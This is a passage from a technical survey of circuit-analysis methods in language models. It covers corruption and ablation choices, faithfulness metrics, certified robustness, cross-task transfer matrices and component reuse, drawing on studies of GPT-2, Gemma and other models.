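In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two corruptions common at the time. One adds strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones. With each, they ran the model on the corrupted prompt and restored clean activations one place at a time.

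For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Meng and colleagues (2022) had used noise on this kind of task and concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in the MLP blocks of its early and middle layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found that the effect of restoring MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16, but this peak almost disappeared when they replaced the words instead. The peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored together.

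For addition and subtraction in the model GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave sharper peaks than adding noise, by a factor of up to four, so noise does not always exaggerate the peaks. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same results.

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they swapped in the other name and scored the model by the probability of the right name, they detected one of the three name mover heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. When they used noise instead, they detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also made head 0.10, which helps detect the repeated name, appear to harm performance.

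Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, this fell to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name. This is weak evidence of disruption, because attention would also split between the names if the noise had only removed the information about which one is repeated. Stronger evidence is that restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise, so noise must have damaged something that restoring those heads could not repair.

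The choice of words to corrupt mattered at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names and left the second "John" alone, five of the six combinations of corruption and score detected all three name movers. None detected the S-inhibition heads. These heads tell the name movers which name to avoid, but "Mary" is no longer in the corrupted prompt, so restoring them leaves the name movers with nothing useful to copy. (Patching in the other direction could still reveal them, since the corrupted prompt has no repeated name for them to act on.)

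With word replacement and the logit difference as the score, corrupting the second "John" revealed seven heads in the circuit's main classes, and corrupting the first two names revealed five. Only three heads appeared in both sets, for a Jaccard index of 0.33. If these circuits were mistaken for those of two different tasks, the tasks might seem to use largely separate mechanisms.

For Greater-Than, Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by adding noise and those found by replacing words as mostly disjoint. Among heads with a positive effect, the index ranges from 0.25 to 0.43, depending on the score. That is low for circuits meant to perform the same task, but far above the roughly 0.02 expected from random sets of five heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, and trying several choices of which words to replace.

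### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept published circuits fixed and changed only how they tested them. The IOI circuit's published score of 87% comes from mean ablation of whole components at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% at specific positions. Replacing the means with activations from single corrupted prompts lowered the scores, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

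Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the edge becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues had tested discovery methods based on resample ablation against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues tested against the circuit that resample ablation requires, and ran all three methods on edges, every method recovered it perfectly.

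Whether the IOI circuit should include the parts that determine whether the model outputs a name depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to include those parts, and mean ablation to exclude them.

This argument works well for zero ablation, which removes different information than the other methods do. It explains less convincingly why mean and resample ablation disagree on IOI. Both replacements come from prompts with three unrelated names, so both remove the relevant names and keep the sentence pattern. Faithfulness also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. An average over few prompts still contains traces of particular names, and this seems more like a measurement problem than a change of task.

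More recent experiments show that the choice of ablation can also change which of two circuits looks better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took known circuits and replaced some of their parts, from a single part up to 75% of them, with the same number from outside the circuit. They then scored each circuit's faithfulness by its KL divergence from the full model under three kinds of ablation. As an independent check, they measured how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts or, for Greater-Than, a correct year. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the faithfulness score favours the one that does worse on this check.

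| Pairs compared | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, two edited circuits | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| IOI, two edited circuits | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| IOI, published circuit and an edited one | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |

On Greater-Than, choosing between two circuits by zero ablation gave the worse one about half the time. Those circuits were on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the alternatives. But zero ablation led to the fewest mistakes in comparisons between the published IOI circuit and edited versions of it, so no method was worst throughout.

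Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts that remain in the circuit receive inputs they would not get in the intact model, and some circuits happen to perform better on these inputs than others. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 misrankings, which supports this explanation, although the researchers had picked these cases from among the persistent ones. The comparison also favours resample ablation, because the independent check uses it too. Some of the disagreement under zero and mean ablation may therefore reflect a different task, as Miller and colleagues would expect. Even so, resample ablation misranked 13% to 24% of pairs among circuits from four automatic discovery methods.

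Circuits can also fail completely under an ablation other than the one used to find them. *Circuit Condensation* reports circuits for completing Python documentation that were found using activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, such circuits had zero accuracy in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, but one in Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.92. Changing the ablation can also remove differences between conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits had a small advantage on their own word-frequency band, but lost it under zero ablation.

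### Robustness to the choice of corruption

A researcher who calls a circuit robust to the corruption may mean that the discovery method finds the same parts under each corruption, or that a circuit found under one corruption stays faithful under another. The strongest version is a proof that the circuit stays faithful for every replacement value in a range.

Robustness to harmless changes in the prompt is different from all of these. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses corruptions that change the answer to discover circuits. It uses corruptions that preserve the answer, such as adding a distracting sentence, to test whether a circuit still works.

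Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, tested both how much the parts of circuits found with different corruptions overlap and how well the circuits transfer between corruptions. They studied ESM-3, a model that fills in hidden amino acids in proteins. Proteins often contain two copies of a segment, and the model can use one copy to complete the other. The researchers corrupted the copy that holds the answer by replacing every amino acid with a similar one, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, or masking it. For each corruption, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

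Similar substitutes gave the smallest circuits, and the circuits from the other corruptions contained most of their parts. Some of this overlap is expected, because the circuits averaged 158 attention heads and 46 MLP blocks. That is most of the model's MLP blocks, so two such circuits would share over a fifth of their parts through these blocks alone. The overlap in neurons is stronger evidence. For repeats whose two copies differ slightly, 83% of the neurons found with similar substitutes were also in the circuits found by shuffling. By comparison, when the researchers changed only the data sample, just 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons found at least once appeared in four or more of five runs.

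Circuits found under one corruption also had comparable faithfulness under the others. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the corruption affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it captures. This is plausible for these four corruptions, which all remove the match between the two copies. Corruptions that remove different information may lead to circuits that capture different mechanisms, and the IOI results suggest that they often do.

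Circuits with few parts in common may still serve the same purpose. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits of SAE features to build steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. In Gemma 2 2B, it kept the target prompts fixed and varied the contrast prompts. For a task on toxic text, using unrelated web text as the contrast reduced the edge overlap with the original circuit to 0.07. The steering vectors still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.60 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and had similar effects. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the prompts were multiple-choice questions. Contrast prompts without this format produced vectors with no effect, probably because the method could not separate sycophancy from the format.

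A researcher can test transfer systematically by evaluating the circuit found with each discovery corruption under every evaluation corruption. The faithfulness values below, for three IOI circuits of equal size, are invented.

| Corruption used for discovery | Evaluation: name swap | Evaluation: mean over unrelated names | Evaluation: zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Mean over unrelated names | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
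| Zero | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Each column needs its own corrupted score in the faithfulness formula, because the model's performance without the circuit depends on the replacement values. Columns can also differ in difficulty, so it helps to divide each value by the one for the circuit found under that column's corruption:

transfer(i→j) = f(C_i, j) / f(C_j, j),

where f(C_i, j) is the faithfulness of the circuit found under corruption i when evaluated under corruption j. Here the name-swap circuit has a transfer of 0.84/0.91, or 0.92, to mean ablation and 0.12/0.78, or 0.15, to zero ablation. The zero-ablation circuit transfers to the other two at about 0.9.

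The first two circuits may have low values in the last column only because they lack parts for grammar and position, which the corruptions used to find them could not reveal. They could still describe the choice of name correctly. The researcher could check this explanation by adding the parts that occur only in the zero-ablation circuit. If the name-swap circuit's faithfulness under zero ablation then rose to about 0.78, the missing parts would be enough to explain its low value. Small differences, such as 0.90 versus 0.86, mean little unless they exceed the variation between repeated runs of the discovery method.

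### Proving faithfulness for a range of values

Any table of this kind covers only the replacement values that the researcher tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit is faithful for every value in a continuous range. They call a circuit C patching-robust if, for each reference input x in a chosen set,

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z).

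Here f_G(x) is the full network's output, and f_C(x | α) is the circuit's output when the rest of the network has activations α. Z is a continuous region of inputs, H(Z) is the set of activations that inputs in Z can produce in the rest of the network, and δ is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate.

To check this condition, Hadad and colleagues pair the full network with a copy that contains the circuit. The full network can receive any input from Z, while the copy receives the fixed input x. The copy computes the circuit's parts as usual and takes all other activations from the full network. A verification program called α,β-CROWN then calculates bounds on the copy's output for all inputs in Z. If the bounds stay within δ of the full network's output on x, the circuit is proven robust. Because the bounds are approximate, the program may fail to prove that a robust circuit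 is robust.

Like ACDC, the discovery algorithm tries to remove parts one by one, but it keeps a removal only if the program can still prove the condition. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked the output only under zero or mean ablation, then tested whether the resulting circuits were patching-robust. The networks were small image classifiers. The circuits consisted of neurons for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

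| Dataset | Robust circuits, zero ablation | Robust circuits, mean ablation | Average size: zero / mean / certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 176 s |

The algorithm ensures that all certified circuits are robust. They are about the same size as the circuits found with zero and mean ablation, so robustness did not require many extra parts on these networks. The certified circuits took longer to find than the others, which took less than a second on average.

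The guarantee applies only to the chosen reference inputs and to activations that inputs in Z can produce. It may not cover zero ablation, because there may be no input in Z that sets all the parts outside the circuit to zero. For language models, a continuous region around the embedding of "John" consists almost entirely of points that correspond to no word, so a proof for that region would have to establish faithfulness on inputs the model never receives. Verification programs also cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

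Proofs of this kind can also make it easier to find circuits without unnecessary parts. With ordinary faithfulness scores, adding parts can make a circuit worse, as happened with the 13-head and 26-head IOI circuits. Hadad and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the proof also covers a continuous range of inputs to the circuit, and if the permitted replacement values include everything those inputs can produce and any combination of activations from different inputs. Removing parts one by one then leads to a circuit from which no further part or group of parts can be removed.

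*Certified Circuits* (2026) certifies that a limited number of edits to the discovery dataset would leave the circuit unchanged. Its method abstains on components for which it cannot make a stable decision. The guarantee is about whether discovery finds the same components, and it does not show that the circuit would stay faithful under other replacement values.

### Circuits after training on corrupted data

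"Corruption" can also mean training a model on deliberately wrong examples, which changes the model itself. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, did this to GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In one dataset, the sentences ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes through this data, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name.

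The name mover heads now promoted the repeated name, and the heads that had suppressed the right answer now suppressed the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads had almost no effect. After training on a second dataset, in which the sentences ended with a random name, the S-inhibition heads suppressed both names and the name movers could no longer copy the right one. A list of important heads would not show that a name mover had started to promote the opposite answer.

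Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the damage is mostly confined to the original circuit. They mainly analysed the heads in that circuit, so they could have missed changes elsewhere. But when they copied each head's attention patterns from the model trained on repeated names into the original model, one head at a time, most of the large effects came from heads in the circuit. When they retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences, the heads returned to their earlier roles, and performance recovered.

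## Running one task's circuit on another task

Overlap can be a poor indicator of what two circuits do, so researchers also run one task's circuit on another task's prompts and measure how much of the model's performance it preserves. They call this the circuit's cross-task faithfulness.

### The procedure

The procedure is the same as for ordinary faithfulness, except that the circuit comes from another task. To find out whether task B's circuit can perform task A, a researcher runs the model on A's clean prompts, leaves the edges in B's circuit alone, and overwrites every other edge with its value from A's corrupted prompts. Scoring the output on A's own metric gives

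F(A, B) = (score with B's circuit − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score).

Task B contributes only its list of edges. If A is IOI and B is Greater-Than, no year ever enters the model.

Hanna and colleagues write the input that a component v receives during this run as

Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ], summed over all edges e = (u, v),

where i_e is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, z_u is what component u writes in the current run, and z′_u is what it writes on the corrupted prompt. Since u's own inputs may be partly corrupted, z_u can differ from what u would write in the intact model. B's circuit can therefore perform A only if it contains complete routes from A's prompt to the output. A few shared edges in the middle of the network are no use by themselves.

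As in the comparison of corruptions, researchers often divide by the faithfulness of A's own circuit:

transfer from B to A = F(A, B) / F(A, A).

Suppose the full model scores 5 on task A's clean prompts and −1 on the corrupted ones. Task A's circuit scores 4.4 on task A, which gives F(A, A) = 5.4/6 = 0.90. Task B's circuit scores 3.5 on task A, so F(A, B) = 4.5/6 = 0.75, and the transfer is 0.75/0.90, or 0.83. Repeating this for every circuit and task gives a transfer matrix. The numbers below are invented.

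| Circuit | Edges | On task A | On task B | On task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| B | 800 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.40 |
| C | 200 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1 |

Each row of the matrix shows which tasks one circuit can perform, and each column shows which circuits can perform one task. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, if task A were copying a string and task B were copying it twice, B's circuit would do most of task A because it contains most of what A needs, but A's circuit would lack something that B needs.

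The 0.40 in the last column is harder to interpret. B and C may share a step, or B's circuit may simply be large enough to contain part of a route for C by luck. In the extreme case, a "circuit" made of the whole graph has a faithfulness of 1 on every task. To check, the researcher could cut B's circuit to its 200 highest-scoring edges and run it on C again. They could also try 800-edge circuits from unrelated tasks. If those reach 0.40 on C as well, the result says little about B. (Size helps only on average, since extra edges can also bring in components that work against the answer.)

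### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues built such a matrix for GPT-2 small. They started with six tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement, gender bias ("The nurse said that" tends to continue with "she"), naming the country for a capital, and hypernymy (completing "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems"). In case no two of these transferred, which would have made it impossible to test whether overlap predicts transfer, they added three tasks closely related to some of the first six. Two are versions of Greater-Than, one with prices and one with a rising sequence of years, and the third is naming the capital of a country. For each task they used the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

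| Pair of tasks | Jaccard index, components | Jaccard index, edges | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Greater-Than | 0.6 or more | About 0.4 | High in both directions |
| Capital to country, country to capital | High | About 0.4 | High in both directions |
| Hypernymy and capital to country | 0.58 | Low | 0.61 for the hypernymy circuit, 0.2 for the other |
| Most other pairs | At least 0.25 | Often 0.05 to 0.15 | Near zero |

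The transfer between the two capital tasks is a little surprising because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, models trained on "A is B" sometimes fail to learn "B is A". Here the training data probably included the facts stated both ways, and the model seems to retrieve them with similar mechanisms.

Across the matrix, transfer had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with component overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Component overlap alone accounted for 74% of the variance in transfer, and adding edge overlap did not improve the fit. Hanna and colleagues still advise against measuring overlap instead of running the transfer experiment. Most pairs of tasks are unrelated and have low overlap and almost no transfer, while a few are close variants and have plenty of both, so a measure that only separates these two groups would still correlate highly with transfer.

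Overlap is much less informative at intermediate values. The circuits for the price and sequence versions of Greater-Than have a component overlap of 0.64 and transfer well in both directions. The hypernymy and capital-to-country circuits have nearly the same overlap, 0.58, but transfer much better in one direction than the other. Overlap here is the Jaccard index, which is symmetric and so cannot predict such a difference. Hanna and colleagues also tried directed containment, which can be asymmetric. It correctly reflected that the hypernymy circuit covers many of the others, but it gave too high a similarity for some pairs, including hypernymy and Greater-Than.

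The asymmetry is probably because the hypernymy circuit is much larger than the rest. It also has moderate faithfulness on subject–verb agreement and gender bias, which have little to do with categories of objects.

The value of 0.61 also overstates how well the hypernymy circuit performs the capital-to-country task. The circuit removes most of the model's preference for the wrong country but leaves at best a weak preference for the right one. The full model's logit difference between the right country and the corrupted prompt's country is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted prompts. Recovering 0.61 of that range brings the difference up to only about 1.1. If the 0.61 is relative to a country circuit whose own faithfulness is 0.85, the difference is about zero.

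High overlap does not guarantee faithfulness even within a single task. The smallest EAP circuit that contains at least 90% of the components in the published IOI circuit has a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than has a faithfulness of 51%.

### String editing and combined circuits

Mondorf and colleagues studied ten string-editing operations that are more obviously related. Six take one string and four take two. For example, swapping exchanges the first and last items of a string, shifting moves the first item to the end, echoing writes the last item one extra time, and repeating writes the whole string twice. The researchers found the circuit for each operation by learning an on/off mask over the activations of their 58-million-parameter transformer.

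Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, scaled here from 0 to 1. The score has no corrupted baseline. A circuit scores well if its output resembles the full model's, which can happen simply because two operations give similar answers. On a six-item string, copying and swapping agree on four items, so the copying circuit scored 0.64 on swapping over all tokens but only 0.01 on the tokens where the two answers differ.

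The circuits for echoing, repeating and swapping were good at copying; the repeating circuit copied 90% of strings correctly. The copying circuit, the smallest of the ten, could not perform the other operations. This pattern would make sense if the other operations include copying as a step, but differences in circuit size would also produce it. The "prepend" circuit, the largest of the four circuits for operations on two strings, did well on all four of those operations.

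The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped an unusual amount, yet they hardly transferred to one another. The table shows the share of strings each circuit got entirely right.

| Circuit | On reversing | On swapping | On shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Swapping | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Shifting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

Accuracy is a strict measure here because one wrong item makes the whole string wrong. Still, someone looking only at overlap would have judged these three operations the most likely to share a mechanism.

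The ablation method may have lowered the transfer. When Mondorf and colleagues ran the copying circuit on swapping prompts, they set everything outside the circuit to its average over copying prompts. Each prompt begins with the name of the operation, so these averages preserve the information that the operation is "copy". The parts outside the circuit may therefore have passed this information to the circuit even though the prompt specified a swap. Averaging over all ten operations would avoid this. The transfer pattern for single-string operations looked different with zero ablation, which carries no such information but also tends to degrade performance.

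Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by set union, keeping every activation in either one. Each number in the table is again the share of strings the circuit got right.

| Task | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing | Repeating, 0.06 | Reversing, 0.00 | 0.78 |
| Shifting | Swapping, 0.07 | Reversing, 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Reversing | Swapping, 0.27 | Repeating, 0.12 | 0.56 |
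| Copying | Repeating, 0.90 | Reversing, 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Reversing | Swapping, 0.27 | Reversing, 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Repeating | Swapping, 0.00 | Repeating, 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Echoing | Reversing, 0.00 | Echoing, 0.93 | 0.06 |

In the first three rows, the unions do far better than either circuit alone. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign of some modularity, with parts of different circuits combining into new abilities. The last three rows show that a union can also lose an ability. The union in the bottom row contains the entire echoing circuit but almost never echoes correctly. The extra activations from the reversing circuit may interfere, and the averages outside the union come from the reversing task, because Mondorf and colleagues always take them from the first circuit.

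It is also unclear how much the gains depend on which circuits are combined. The union of the repeating and reversing circuits may contain more of the echoing circuit than either alone. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to the repeating circuit and measuring how often it echoes correctly would be a useful comparison.

### Language and arithmetic

People with severe impairments of grammar can sometimes still do arithmetic, which suggests that the brain handles the two separately. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, asked whether language models do too. They compared ten tasks in five models of up to 8 billion parameters, using EAP-IG and 500 pairs of prompts per task. In the main comparison, each circuit consisted of the top 2.5% of edges.

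The tasks include three-term sums written in digits or in words, converting an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" into words without calculating it, and finding the part of an expression to calculate first. In one language task, the model finds the head word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence, which is meant to resemble finding the first part to calculate. Other language tasks test verb agreement, gendered pronouns and hypernymy. The table gives F(A, B) for five of the tasks in Qwen3-8B, before dividing by F(A, A).

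| Circuit | Arithmetic | Writing out | Parsing an expression | Parsing a sentence | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Writing out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing an expression | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

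Circuits for sums transfer well between digits and words. The circuit for sums in words has a faithfulness of 0.61 on sums in digits, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on digits, and transfer in the other direction is nearly as good. Circuits for the two parsing tasks transfer poorly in both directions, with faithfulness of 0.14 and 0.18. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate, even when the tasks involve similar structure. They relate this to broader work by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), which they describe as evidence that grammatical form and wider task-solving need not depend on the same internal representations.

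The matrix supports one half of this conclusion better than the other. The arithmetic circuit barely works on verb agreement, pronouns and hypernymy, with faithfulness from −0.01 to 0.07. But the circuits for those three tasks have a faithfulness of 0.23 to 0.29 on arithmetic, which is 38% to 48% of what arithmetic's own circuit achieves. General-purpose parts that most tasks need could explain this transfer, but fully separate circuits should show almost none.

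The language tasks also don't form a clear group. The hypernymy circuit transfers better to arithmetic (0.29) than to verb agreement (0.07) or pronouns (0.08), and the sentence-parsing circuit doesn't transfer to verb agreement at all. The circuits for parsing a sentence and writing out an expression transfer to each other at 0.45 and 0.47, perhaps because both tasks depend on picking the right item out of the prompt. The results therefore fit a model with many partly separate mechanisms at least as well as a model with one mechanism for language and another for arithmetic.

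Some of the transfer seems to come from scoring only the first token of the answer. The verb-agreement circuit has a faithfulness of 0.31 on parsing an expression, which is higher than the sentence-parsing circuit's. When the answer is "2 * 5", the circuit gets credit for favouring "2". Kisako and colleagues also scored complete answers, and most linguistic circuits did worse on this task under that scoring, especially those for verb agreement, pronouns and hypernymy.

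Circuit size also affects the comparison. At 2.5% of the edges, the arithmetic circuit recovers only 0.60 of the full model's effect, while the writing-out circuit recovers 0.98 and may contain edges it doesn't need. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 for each task, the writing-out circuits transferred less. They think this removes surplus edges and represents the tasks more accurately. The broad separation between arithmetic and language remained, and they consider it clearer.

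### Small denominators

Dividing by F(A, A) can distort the matrix. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for parsing an expression has a faithfulness of only 0.24 on its own task, and the hypernymy circuit scores 0.26 on that task. After division, the hypernymy circuit appears to transfer perfectly, at 1.08, although neither circuit can do the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the verb agreement circuit overshoots on its own task, with a faithfulness of 1.60. The pronoun circuit nearly matches the full model on that task, at 0.94, but division lowers its score to 0.59. Kisako and colleagues warn that small values of F(A, A) can inflate the result, and they publish the undivided values for all five models.

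The denominator in F can cause worse problems. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small and measured its faithfulness on that prompt, so averaging edge scores over different prompts could not cause a poor score. For one prompt, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.267 away from the ideal value of 1 with 31 edges, but about 80 away with more edges.

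Such extreme values occurred mainly on prompts where the full model's effect, its clean score minus its corrupted score, was close to zero. The absolute gap between the circuit's and the full model's scores tended to be smaller on those prompts. For example, the full model's effect might be 0.5 on one prompt and 0.002 on another, while the circuit's effects are 0.4 and 0.042.

| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Absolute gap | Faithfulness |
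|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.04 | 21 |

The circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt, but its faithfulness there looks absurd.

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation for why prompts with small effects do worse in relative terms. On prompts where the model's effect is larger, the most important edges contribute much more, while minor edges contribute about the same. Minor edges therefore supply a larger share of a small effect, and a circuit of fixed size leaves most of them out. They consider the extreme values largely harmless because these values do not mean that the circuit has failed.

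The values are more of a problem when a researcher averages them. The mean of the two ratios in the table is 10.9. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 0.442/0.502, or 0.88, which describes the circuit far better. Hanna and colleagues normalise the circuit's performance on the task as a whole, which limits the influence of any one prompt. Kisako and colleagues' formula averages the ratio over individual prompts. With 500 prompts, one as extreme as the worst case above would move the average by about 0.16, enough to change the interpretation of many cells in their matrix.

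The problem is probably greater for transfer than for ordinary faithfulness. Researchers usually study tasks the model performs well, but a wide set of tasks often includes some it performs poorly. Kisako and colleagues included mathematical word problems on which accuracy was only 11% to 37%. Hanna and colleagues dropped hypernymy prompts on which GPT-2 small had a probability difference below 0.1. Dropping such prompts keeps the denominators away from zero but limits the result to prompts the model handles well. It is safer to publish the full model's clean and corrupted scores next to the matrix, along with the absolute gap for each cell.

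### Keeping edges or keeping components

The procedure above keeps only the edges in B's circuit. This is edge-level evaluation. Many researchers instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Writing C for the circuit's edges,

edge-level: the edge from u to v stays clean if (u, v) is in C

source-level: the edge from u to v stays clean if (u, w) is in C for any component w.

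Source-level evaluation can keep far more edges clean than the circuit contains. In Pythia-1.4b, the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted have on average 2.8% of the graph's 80,581 edges, or about 2,250. The graph has 409 possible sources (384 heads, 24 MLP blocks and the input embedding), so this is between five and six edges per source. If these edges were scattered at random, almost every source with many outgoing edges would have at least one in the circuit, and source-level evaluation would keep about 98% of the graph clean. Real circuits concentrate their edges in fewer sources, but a good source-level score may still depend heavily on edges that the discovery method rejected.

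Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation made accuracy appear up to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level evaluation did. A gap that large can make a circuit that fails at its task seem to account for nearly all of it.

Source-level evaluation makes circuits look more alike in a transfer matrix. If two circuits have the same source components but no edges in common, source-level evaluation keeps the same part of the graph for both, so their rows in the matrix are identical for any set of tasks. Under edge-level evaluation, one circuit might work on a task where the other fails completely. Two researchers could therefore study the same pair of circuits and reach opposite conclusions about whether a mechanism is shared.

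Hanna et al. and Kisako et al. overwrite every edge outside the circuit, so their matrices are at edge level. Mondorf et al. select activations instead, and every later component can read any activation that remains. This is reasonable for studying which activations matter, but their transfer values are not comparable with edge-level ones because their circuits include many connections that an edge-level method might have removed.

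### Circuits that work but that the model does not use

Even a perfect edge-level score shows only that B's circuit can produce the right behaviour on A's prompts. The intact model may produce it in another way. Suppose the intact model has three routes on task A. Route 1 raises the score by 4. Route 2 also raises it by 4, but route 3 takes route 2's output and cancels it, so the full model's effect is 4, all from route 1. On task B, route 3 is inactive and the model depends on route 2, so B's circuit consists of route 2 alone. Because this circuit excludes route 3, nothing cancels route 2 when the circuit is run on task A, and its effect is also 4. F(A, B) is therefore exactly 1, although route 2 makes no net difference to A in the intact model.

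Such cancellation is plausible, since the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has heads that write against the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues raise a similar concern about hypernymy. A version of EAP-IG that uses KL divergence found a fully faithful hypernymy circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits based on direct patching did much worse. They caution that the method may have done this by omitting important heads that work against the answer. A circuit without those heads could also do better on other tasks than the same components do in the intact model, which might partly explain why the hypernymy circuit transfers unusually widely.

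The same doubt applies to the unions of string-editing circuits. The activations from the repeating and reversing circuits are enough to echo 78% of strings, but when the model itself echoes a string, it may combine those activations differently or not at all. Methods that learn a mask by matching the model's output are particularly prone to this problem, because any combination of parts that gives the right output can score well. Mondorf and colleagues checked their method on four small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered the correct neurons in all of them. But such models probably have few spare parts that could form an alternative circuit, so the result is weaker evidence about trained networks.

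A researcher can look for such cases by ablating B's circuit in the intact model while it performs task A. In the example with three routes, this would leave the score unchanged, showing that the model does not depend on route 2 for A. However, the test can understate the model's reliance on a circuit when backup components take over from ablated parts that the model normally uses, as they do for IOI.

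## Telling shared mechanisms from parts that every task needs

The circuits for two tasks may share components because the model uses one algorithm for both, or because it needs those components for nearly everything it does. An MLP block that turns word embeddings into a more useful form is an example of the second kind. The overlap can be equally large in both cases, so its size doesn't settle which explanation is right. Cross-task faithfulness doesn't either, because a circuit may transfer to another task largely through general-purpose parts.

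### The case for reuse

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. In both tasks the model has to choose between a few candidates in the prompt and copy one of them, although the tasks look unrelated. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, because GPT-2 small did poorly on Colored Objects, and traced both circuits backwards from the output by path patching.

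Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 are in both, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.78. Two random sets of the same sizes (29 and 28 heads) would have an index of about 0.04. Both circuits use duplicate token, induction and mover heads, with "pencil" as the repeated word in place of "John". They differ in the step before the mover heads, where IOI has three inhibition heads and Colored Objects has three "content gatherer" heads, which give the mover heads information about which object the question refers to. The other unshared head is a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to and matters only in IOI.

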